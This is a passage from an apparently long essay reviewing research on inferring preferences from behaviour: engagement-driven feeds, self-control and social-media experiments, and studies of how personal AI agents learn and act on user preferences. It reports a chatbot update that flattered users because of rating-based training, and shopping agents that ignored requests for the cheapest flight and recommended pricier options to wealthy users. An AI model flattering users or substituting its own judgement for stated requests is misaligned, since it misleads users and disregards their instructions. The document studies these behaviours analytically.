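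Suppose each video is worth v to the reflective self while it is still interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough it tries to leave, but after each video there is a probability p that the impulsive self keeps watching anyway. These extra videos are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost it W each. On average:

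videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table compares a service's original feed with three possible replacements, when W is 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Spreads similar material over more videos | 1.4 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |
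| Harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Any of the replacements raises viewing from five videos to nine. A company that took this as a sign of happier users would be right about the feed that stays interesting and wrong about the other two. If it then made the last feed even harder to stop watching, viewing would rise to ten videos and the net benefit would fall to zero. Making it harder still would cause viewing to drop suddenly to nothing, because the reflective self would expect to lose by opening the app and would stay away.

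These mistakes don't depend on the company's motives. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plug-in that re-ranked posts using only the user's past activity would have the same problem. Their model measures benefit by what the user's reflective self prefers, so someone who thinks the self watching at eleven at night is the better judge at that moment would calculate the benefit differently.

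A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in viewing. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

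Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. When those users watched the reminders, it counted this as interest and later showed them more celebrity content. Luo and colleagues regard this as a better match between the feed and users' tastes. They may be right, but users who enjoyed the new feed more and users who found it harder to stop would both have stayed longer. The main outcomes were time spent and the mix of videos, so we can't tell which group was larger or how well users slept.

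### What people say afterwards and choose in advance

Asking users what they think of a feed is one way to distinguish these cases. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

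Participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the latest posts from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary). But they rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political posts from those accounts. The political posts chosen by the algorithm were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose posts than when the latest posts came first.

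For political posts, the algorithm seems to have wrongly treated attention as a sign of approval. Someone who replies to an infuriating post may not want to see another. But the differences in ratings were small, and across all posts the algorithm did no worse than showing the latest ones. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

These ratings may not persuade someone who trusts choices over words, since people give up nothing by making them. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that is less open to this objection because it let people make choices about their own future use. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use the app to set daily limits, which took effect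 the next day.

Of the participants who could set limits on their own use, 89% did so without being paid to. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and they were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People would have little reason to pay for a restriction on themselves if they expected to make only choices they agreed with.

Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Use therefore depends partly on past use, which is a problem for anyone who treats each evening's viewing as independent evidence of what the viewer likes.

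Combining the two results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so two people with the same two hours of use could differ in whether they wanted most of it.

These estimates count use as excessive if people would have chosen less of it in advance, so they depend on the judgement that the viewer's lunchtime limit should count for more than the decision to dismiss it at eleven. The effects on well-being were smaller than the effects on use. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people paid to cut down and by 0.04 among those who could set limits, though the second increase could be due to chance. But the study measured at most six weeks of reduced use,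 and better sleep or new hobbies could take longer to make a difference.

### Options that nobody can choose alone

A user with perfect self-control might still use a service they wished did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. A student would receive a randomly chosen offer only if it was at least as high as the amount they named. This gave students a reason to answer truthfully, because naming too much could lose them a deal they wanted and naming too little could commit them to one they didn't.

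TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their own accounts, and Instagram users wanted $47. Economists would normally take these amounts as the value of the apps to their users. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the student's own. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid something, as would 46% of Instagram users.

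Both sets of answers make sense if being the only one to leave is unpleasant. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, then on these averages using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and giving it up alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. The student is therefore better off using TikTok as long as everyone else does, but would be better off still if nobody used it.

Treating behaviour as preference fails here because many students would prefer an option that none of them can choose alone. The two friends who meet every week at the noisy café have the same problem, since neither can choose where both of them go. A company could collect perfect data on every student's choices without observing what they would choose for the whole campus.

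In the same experiment with map apps, by contrast, students still valued the apps when everyone would have to give them up, so the results for TikTok and Instagram probably don't come from a general dislike of technology companies or from how the researchers asked the question. In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that users who wished their network could be without the platforms most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. Many non-users also wanted the platforms gone. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for the campus to be without it for four weeks.

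The exact amounts are less certain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and they may have liked the apps less than other students did. The group deactivation also depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance that it would happen at about 45%. Those who thought the deactivation more likely gave Instagram a lower value, so the averages may understate how much students wanted Instagram gone.

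The answers also depend on the question. While 60% of TikTok users would have paid for four weeks without TikTok on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a break or a quieter campus more than a world without TikTok.

School phone restrictions are a closer test of what happens when a whole group stops together. Allcott and colleagues report that at least 37 American states had adopted them by May 2026, and cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the restrictions can improve students' well-being or academic performance. But the restrictions cover phones in general and apply only at school, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from removing the fear of missing out on social media.

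### Clicks meant for the algorithm

People who know that an algorithm is learning from them may click to shape what it learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They built a music player and analysed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited. They told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. In fact, everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same collection.

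In a five-minute session, participants who thought likes mattered more used the like and dislike buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered more. Participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups are unlikely to have had very different tastes, and the difference must come mainly from what they believed about the algorithm.

The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times on average and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening time to provide more information.

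Nearly half of participants said they do similar things on real services. Some ignore songs they enjoy because they don't want dozens of similar recommendations, and others keep separate accounts for different moods. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, a 2025 study, reviews earlier research on TikTok users who follow accounts and share posts partly to change what other people see, because they think the platform suppresses marginalised groups.

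A company that treats a click as a simple reaction to a song or video will misunderstand users who click strategically to influence their recommendations. Its data may also become misleading when it changes its algorithm or when users change their minds about how the algorithm works. But strategic clicks don't necessarily make recommendations worse. A listener who skips a guilty pleasure to avoid hearing it all week may seem to dislike the song, but the skip still helps the service choose what to play that week.

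### Dangerous jobs and flattering chatbots

Some governments use a similar inference from behaviour to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,000 a year more than a safer job. Each year, ten thousand workers in the dangerous job earn an extra $10 million in total, and on average one more of them dies. An economist could conclude that preventing one death is worth $10 million to these workers. A government that used this figure would approve a safety rule costing $8 million for each death it prevents, but reject one costing $15 million.

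This calculation assumes that workers know the risk. If they think it is only 1 in 20,000, they want $1,000 for half as much danger, which implies they value preventing a death at $20 million. The government would then be wrong to reject the $15 million rule, and workers would die who could have been saved at a cost they considered reasonable.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust such figures. People are bad at evaluating small changes in risk. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways that affect pay, and the people who take them may not have typical preferences. Poverty could distort the figure too, since a worker with no other offers may accept very little for the danger, much as the walker in the well would pay a great deal for the rope.

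Abdel Haq and colleagues instead asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories with randomly varied income, age at death and other details. This avoids the need to judge small probabilities and makes it easier to separate longevity from everything else about a job. But it shares the usual weakness of stated preferences, which is that respondents don't have to live with their choices.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

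Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. The testers' unease was a better guide than the measurements.

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer when they read it. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may be pleased, but will only find out later whether the advice was good. Like the worker who underestimates a risk, this user lacks information that affects the value of what they are choosing. The episode also shows that asking people what they like does not necessarily fix the problems with engagement measures, since ratings misled OpenAI even though they are closer to stated preferences than to purchases.

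### Measures other than engagement

Many platforms already survey their users about satisfaction, but they receive far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they can't easily use the answers to rank every post. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* suggests using the surveys to check whether engagement reflects satisfaction. If changes that increase viewing tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on viewing.

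The company could also ask viewers how much they had wanted to watch. With the feed that is harder to stop watching, viewers want five videos on average and watch nine. The four extra videos imply that p/(1 − p) is 4, so p is 0.8. The company could not have worked this out from the viewing log alone. But it shouldn't simply try to minimise unwanted viewing, because it could do that by driving everyone away.

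Surveys also have problems. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 posts that each Twitter user had rated and selected the ten that the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as the algorithm's selection did.

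The ratings may still have been right about what users wanted. People may sincerely prefer to read their own side, and a feed that satisfies them may still be bad for political life. The researchers also had few civil posts from opponents to offer, because they had only 20 posts per person and the algorithm had selected half of those for engagement. When they broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

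Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports the argument that a company can detect unhappy users by tracking whether people still use its service months later. In the model, users do leave once the net benefit falls below zero, which this engagement measure should pick up. But a viewer whose benefit has fallen from 5 to 1 keeps coming back.

Tracking departures works better when users differ. Suppose another viewer has more interesting things to do, so that W is 1.2 instead of 1. This viewer gets a net benefit of 4 from the original feed but −0.8 from the one that is harder to stop watching, so they leave. If a company saw sessions getting longer while the number of users fell, it would have good reason to worry about the users who remained.

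Whether people leave a service reveals less about their preferences when habit or fear of missing out keeps them there. In Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, the average TikTok user stayed despite being $24 worse off than they would have been on a campus without it. High retention can therefore mean that a service is good, or that leaving while others stay is worse than staying.

Short delays might provide better evidence of what people prefer. Allcott and colleagues let some participants override the time limit immediately, made others wait two, five or 20 minutes, and did not let some override it at all. If temptation passes quickly, a person deciding whether to use an app in a few minutes' time is closer to a considered choice. A company could measure how many people still want to continue after the wait. Users can dismiss most limits built into phones at once, so when the nightly viewer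 dismisses one at eleven, the company learns little about whether they would still want to continue even two minutes later.

### Mistakes and motives

Better measures will help only if companies want to use them. The Chinese video platform earns money from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depend on people using the app. Its managers may have wanted viewers to sleep, and the recommender may have undone their campaign by accident. But once they knew that the reminders had increased late-night use, correcting the mistake would have cost them money.

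Companies can also profit from making it unpleasant not to use a product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. This may lead people to buy an iPhone to avoid the stigma of green bubbles, even if they don't think it is a better phone. A company that benefits from this has little reason to find out whether its customers wish the whole market were different.

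In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their social media platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues note that the case was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. Liability could give companies a financial reason to correct errors that currently make them money, but a negligence verdict in one case doesn't show how much of the overuse elsewhere is deliberate.

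The cases outside social media help to separate poor inference from poor incentives. A safety regulator earns nothing from undervaluing a worker's life, so if it relies on a misleading wage figure, the problem is mostly poor inference, and better data on what workers believe would help. OpenAI also made an error of inference, but users complained publicly and it had a strong reason to respond. On social media, poor inference and a poor incentive can reinforce each other, because the misleading measure is also closely tied to revenue.

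One way to test whether companies have misunderstood their users would be to give them convincing evidence that a popular feature makes users worse off, and see what they do. If they remove it, they had probably misunderstood their users, but if they keep it, better inference alone would not have solved the problem. The same test would apply to companies that sell advertising inside personal agents.

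### How large is the harm?

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American social media users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. On these figures, people use social media more than they would like but still benefit from it overall.

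Bursztyn and colleagues' results make that comparison less reassuring. Estimates of a platform's value usually assume that everyone else keeps using it, so they include what people would pay to avoid being left out. When the researchers removed that assumption, TikTok's average value to its student users fell from $55 to −$24. If the same were true of the wider population, the larger estimates would partly measure how much people want to escape a problem that the platforms create. The study can't establish this, because its participants were a self-selected group of students.

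The evidence for some harm is fairly strong, since it includes people paying to restrict their own use, but the total size of the harm is much less certain. The self-control experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, and it included nobody under 18. Participants also had guidance in setting their limits, and fewer might have used them without it.

A better experiment would run for a year or more and assign whole groups of friends, or whole campuses, to different feeds. This would capture effects on friends and non-users that experiments on individuals miss. Researchers would record sleep, satisfaction the next morning, and whether people would choose in advance to keep their feed, as well as time spent. Allcott and colleagues particularly want research that separates features people would choose to keep from those they use but would rather be without.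 They also want platforms to share more data with independent researchers, who can't run such studies on a large scale by themselves.

Economists could ask workers in dangerous jobs what they think the risks are and use their answers to recalculate the value of preventing a death. A laboratory could ask chatbot users to rate the same advice when they receive it and again a few weeks later, when they have seen how it turned out.

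## How accurately personal agents learn what their users want

A personal agent can have much more information about its user than a video service has, so it should be better at guessing what the user wants. Researchers have started to measure how well agents predict their users' choices, and what agents do with personal information when they have no instructions for using it.

### Showing an agent or telling it

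Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller had not thought to rule out. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce an experiment on whether people communicate their preferences better by writing instructions or by letting an agent see their past choices.

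Ellis and Huang analysed results from 267 American adults. Each subject made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose, with their choices visible on screen. Later they made 13 more choices between new but similar lotteries. For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the first 13 choices and the other the prompt, and both tried to predict the later choices. An agent's decision could determine a subject's bonus, which gave subjects a reason to write a good prompt.

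The agent that saw a subject's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones correctly, and the agent that read the subject's prompt predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the subject got 65%. Compared with having no information, seeing the choices added about 1.2 correct predictions over 13 questions, and reading the prompt added about 0.8. The advantage of choices over the prompt is statistically reliable but small. Two choices were enough to match the prompt, as long as they were not between lotteries where the better option was obvious.

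Words seem able to convey everything the choices reveal about a subject. When Claude wrote a description of each subject from the 13 choices, an agent using that description was right 73% of the time. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters. The subjects' own prompts averaged 239, and the subjects left out information that they could in principle have written down. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, was right 75% of the time, as was the agent that saw the choices.

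The choice-based agent was more accurate for 46% of subjects and the prompt-based agent for 28%, with no difference for the rest. The prompt-based agent did worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone might take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so the theory implies that the person should choose the same way both times. Ellis and Huang gave each subject four opportunities to show such reversals. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the prompt-based agent and 2.6 for the choice-based agent. People who show these reversals may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

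Subjects also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were inaccurate. This casts doubt on Krier's hope that competition will favour agents that serve their users, since users may not be able to tell which ones do.

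The study measures how well an agent predicts a person's choices, which is a weaker test than whether it serves their welfare. The gap between the two may be small for lotteries, but it is much larger for the nightly viewer. If the viewer keeps watching on 95 nights out of 100, an agent with only the viewing log can score 95% by predicting "another video" every night, while an agent that takes the breakfast remark seriously and predicts "bed" will score 5%. Ranking the agents by accuracy would favour the one that had learned nothing about the viewer's wish to stop. Ellis and Huang acknowledge the problem and suggest studying cases where present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, makes people's true preferences unclear.

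When a user's behaviour log and written prompt conflict, which one an agent follows depends partly on who built the model. Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both sources and tested it on questions where they led to different predictions. Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the companies train their models. A user who switched from Claude to GPT-5.4 could find the agent giving less weight to their instructions without having asked it to.

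### Working backwards from the agent's choices

If users can't judge their agents well, perhaps an economist could do it for them by studying what the agents choose. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, supposes that an agent follows its user's ranking some of the time and a ranking of its own the rest of the time. If α is the share of the time it follows the user, then:

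agent's observed choices = α × user's choices + (1 − α) × agent's own choices

Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity between the two rankings its alignment. An agent that always defers to the user, but has very different tastes, will make the same choices as an agent that shares the user's tastes. The difference matters if the agents start to defer less, because only the first agent's user would notice a change.

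In the model, each ranking gives every option a fixed score, and the chance of picking an option is proportional to its score. Suppose α is one half, and the user scores an Italian restaurant 3, a Thai one 2 and an Indian one 1, while the agent scores them 1, 2 and 3.

| Restaurants open | User's choices | Agent's own choices | What an observer sees the agent choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Thai, Indian | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
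| Italian, Thai | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The agent picks Italian and Thai equally often when all three restaurants are open, but picks Thai more often than Italian when the Indian one closes. An agent with a single set of fixed scores wouldn't do that, because closing one restaurant doesn't change the scores of the others. The shift suggests that the agent also uses a second ranking.

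An observer who also knows the user's choices can then work out α. If α is assumed to be one quarter, subtracting a quarter of the user's choices from the agent's leaves a remainder that favours Thai over Italian by 6 to 5 with three restaurants open and by 26 to 19 with two. No fixed scores fit both ratios. With α at one half, the remainder favours Thai by 2 to 1 in both cases, which fixed scores can fit. Suleymanov proves that only one value of α works whenever the agent's choices differ from the user's. Once the observer has α, they can also work out the agent's own scores.

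This result is encouraging for laboratories. Outside them, an observer may see only what the agent chose, because the user has delegated the decision. With four or more options, the observer can almost always recover both the user's ranking and the agent's own, but cannot tell which is which. An agent that follows its user's ranking three quarters of the time looks the same as one that follows it a quarter of the time, if the two rankings are swapped. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer needs information beyond the choices, but much less of it here, and a short interview with the user about restaurants would probably be enough.

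The method also assumes that the user's choices follow fixed scores. Erna's don't, since she takes the apple only when there is other fruit in the bowl. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by giving the agent an artificial user whose choices do follow fixed scores, but real users may let manners affect their choices, as Erna does.

An agent may also recommend the wrong thing because it has misunderstood the options. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the AI defines economics more broadly than the user does. They assume only that the AI gets basic relations between categories right, so that anything it counts as economics it also counts as social science.

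Even this weak assumption allows some inference. Suppose an agent recommends the Thai restaurant when its user asks for somewhere in the old town, and the Italian one when the user asks about the whole city. The agent must have counted the Thai restaurant as part of the city, so it ranks the Italian one higher. But if it never recommends the Indian restaurant, an observer can't tell whether it ranks that restaurant last or never considered it. Kops and Tsakas conclude that all of an agent's recommendations may agree with the user's preferences even if its underlying ranking does not. The disagreement could appear later if the Indian restaurant moves to a street that the agent recognises as part of the old town.

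To recover the agent's whole ranking, Kops and Tsakas need a much stronger assumption, in effect that the agent consistently swaps labels, as if it had mixed up the restaurants' names. Language models' misunderstandings are unlikely to be so consistent. It would be more practical to have the agent list the options it considered, so that a user who gets a bad recommendation can see whether to correct the agent's idea of their taste or its idea of the old town.

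### Learning the reason for a choice

An agent can predict someone's choices well for the wrong reason, and the mistake may not show until circumstances change. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical healthcare assistant whose user always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. If the assistant has learned that the user prefers family medicine, rather than doctors who explain, it won't be useful when the user needs a specialist.

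Their benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model first reads examples of a user's choices between AI tools. The chosen tool in each example has both a particular value and a particular style. It might prioritise avoiding harm and use formal language, while the rejected tool prioritises justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict a choice in which the researchers have swapped the styles, so the tool that avoids harm is now the informal one. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. Guessing would give 0.5, but nine models averaged 0.30, so they usually followed the style.

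The examples fit both explanations equally well, so predicting from the style is not exactly an error. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that it isn't always reasonable to expect a prediction based on the value. More worryingly, telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they kept mentioning the style in their reasoning. Results were almost the same whether the models had seen five examples or 40. Extra examples in which the style and the value still coincided could not have helped even a perfect reasoner.

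The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented. They seem to have trouble spotting a value in a series of choices, which supports Edelman and colleagues' case for recording people's reasons. If a patient tells the assistant "I chose her because she explains things", it doesn't have to guess the reason. However, all nine models had come out by April 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. The benchmark also doesn't compare the models with people on its main task. The people who checked the examples knew in advance which value the user preferred, so their high scores don't show how well they would have inferred it.

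Records from several services can help an agent tell some coincidences from real preferences. In Wang and colleagues' test, 15 people downloaded their data from companies such as Amazon and Google and let an agent process it on their own computers. For each participant, the agent received a list that mixed products they later bought with 40 they hadn't bought, and it had to pick out the purchases. With a year of Amazon records, it put at least one real purchase in its top five 86.6% of the time. Adding Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90.0%.

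Adding participants' Google, Amazon and Twitter data to their YouTube history helped the agent more when it recommended YouTube videos outside their usual interests. Participants said whether they would want to watch these videos, without knowing what data the agent had used. They said yes to 45.3% when the agent had only their YouTube history, and to 58.3% when it also had the other data. For videos close to what they already watched, the figure rose only from 61.5% to 64.6%.

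These gains are useful, but the test compared the same agent with more and less data. It did not compare the agent with the recommenders that Amazon and YouTube use, which also learn from millions of other customers. "Would want to watch" is also a judgement made before watching, so the nightly viewer could sincerely say it about every video they later wish they had skipped.

### What agents do with a user's wealth

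More information about a user can also lead an agent away from what the user asked for. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal shopping assistants for 32 invented users, all called Alex. Finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood each had two versions, and the users covered every combination. The agents searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, then recommended five options. In most conditions they could also look up facts about Alex or read Alex's email.

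The researchers compared the average price of the options recommended to the 16 wealthy users and the 16 poor ones. Both groups made identical requests and the prices never changed, so any systematic gap had to come from the users' personal information. Nobody had told the agents to consider wealth, and no seller was paying them to do so. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category where they produced enough valid results.

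| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid results |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

The table shows how much more expensive the recommendations were for wealthy users, averaged over several kinds of request. One was "Find me a flight", and for requests like that a larger gap could mean better service or worse. A wealthy Alex may well prefer a direct flight in business class, and a poor Alex may be relieved not to have to scroll past it. A good human assistant would also take a client's budget into account. Priyanshu and colleagues measured prices rather than satisfaction, and their invented users couldn't report whether they liked their flights.

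The agents mostly shifted their recommendations towards more expensive flights. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, they recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. When the request mentioned no preference about price, recommendations for wealthy users moved up the price list by 36 percentage points on average, while those for poor users hardly moved. These agents are applying a generalisation about rich people to individual users, so a rich user who hates paying for legroom would get the same recommendations. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) similarly reports that using AI agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse.

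The ambiguity disappears when the user states an aim. Asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, although the cheapest on the list cost $91. An agent that followed the request would recommend the five cheapest flights to everyone, at an average price somewhat above $91. Wealthy users might enjoy a more expensive flight, but they asked for the cheapest. The models' responses rarely mentioned that price had been weighed against comfort, so a user would have had to search the list to find out.

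Other models did much better. With the same request, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude had the largest gap overall. A model that makes strong assumptions about wealth when the request is vague may drop most of them when the request is clear. A $200 limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that reduction comes from the limit itself, because flights that cost between $91 and $200 can't differ by more than $109.

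An agent can also take a stated preference too far. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that agents in shopping tests treated a statement of what the user cared about as all-or-nothing. Once the profile mentioned price, they chose almost entirely on price and largely ignored ratings, whatever the user gave up as a result. Such an agent would buy the traveller the cheap ticket with the terrible layover. To choose well, it would need to know how much the traveller would pay to avoid the layover, and it can't work that out from the word "cheapest" or from a bank balance.

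Hiding the financial part of the profile from the agents fixed the problem, leaving flight gaps between −$11 and $17. Hiding other sensitive facts mostly didn't help, and sometimes made the gap larger. Without access to employment information, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, and Claude Opus 4.8's from $284 to $317. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents gave more weight to the financial information that remained.

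Hiding the profile didn't solve the problem either, because the agents could work out a user's wealth from email. One message about a tax return mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. When agents could see only the subject lines, which were the same for both, the gap between wealthy and poor users vanished. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was largest when it could open just two emails, at $248 for flights, and fell to $59 when it could read all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails it nearly always opened the two financial ones first. Giving an agent less information about a person can therefore lead to worse results if it picks the wrong messages to read.

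GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but barely used them when recommending flights, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. Each test was a single request with a neutral system prompt, and the users were either clearly rich or clearly poor. The gap might be smaller with real people, who send mixed signals, and larger with agents that have long memories.

### When an agent learns from its own suggestions

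Suppose Alex, who is wealthy, glances at a recommended business-class ticket, assumes the agent has checked the alternatives, and accepts. The agent records that Alex likes business class and recommends it first on the next trip, and Alex accepts again. After ten trips the agent has a consistent record of Alex choosing business class, but much of that record reflects the agent's own first guess.

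The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes a cycle by which agents normally learn. The agent acts on its estimate of the user's preferences, the user responds, and the agent uses the response to refine its estimate. According to the survey, this cycle will gradually bring agents closer to what their users want. That will happen if users object when the agent is wrong, but if they usually go along with it, the agent will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

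We can see how much this matters with some invented numbers. Say Alex accepts a suggestion 90% of the time when it suits them and 80% of the time when it doesn't, because saying no means more searching. Each business-class ticket Alex accepts then multiplies the odds that they like business class by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. An agent that started with even odds should be about 76% sure after ten acceptances. If the agent instead assumes that Alex would accept an unsuitable ticket only 10% of the time, each acceptance multiplies the odds by nine, and the same ten acceptances bring them to about 3.5 billion to one. A refusal would be much more informative than an acceptance, since Alex is twice as likely to refuse a ticket that doesn't suit them as one that does.

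Alex's tastes may also change, since people can come to value things more after choosing them. Kanwal and Tran cite research on this effect going back to a 1956 study by the psychologist Jack Brehm. They also cite a critical review of the method such studies use, so the size of the effect is open to question. If the effect is real, Alex may come to love business class because the agent kept booking it. The record would then be accurate, but it would not show that the first booking was a good idea.

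Institutions have the same problem. The Chinese video platform set off this kind of cycle by accident when its recommender treated watching a bedtime reminder as interest in celebrities. A personal agent could be more exposed in one respect, because people use an agent so they don't have to look at the alternatives, while a shopper on a website at least sees the other products on the page.

An agent can protect itself by keeping track of where its evidence came from. A ticket that Alex asked for without prompting should count for much more than one that the agent suggested and Alex accepted. The agent could also occasionally show a few real alternatives, including some it expects Alex to reject. This takes a little of Alex's attention, but it lets the agent observe choices that it did not make itself. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps some of the necessary records.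 It stores each preference as a belief about the user, together with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it. "Flew business class to Chicago after a recommendation" is a more accurate entry than "likes business class" because it records what happened without assuming a preference.

### Asking, showing and confirming

An agent can correct a wrong guess by asking the user, but Ellis and Huang's results suggest that a general request for preferences is a poor question. The agent could learn more by offering the traveller two tickets, one $250 cheaper but with a 14-hour layover. This would also remind the traveller about layovers, which they had forgotten to mention.

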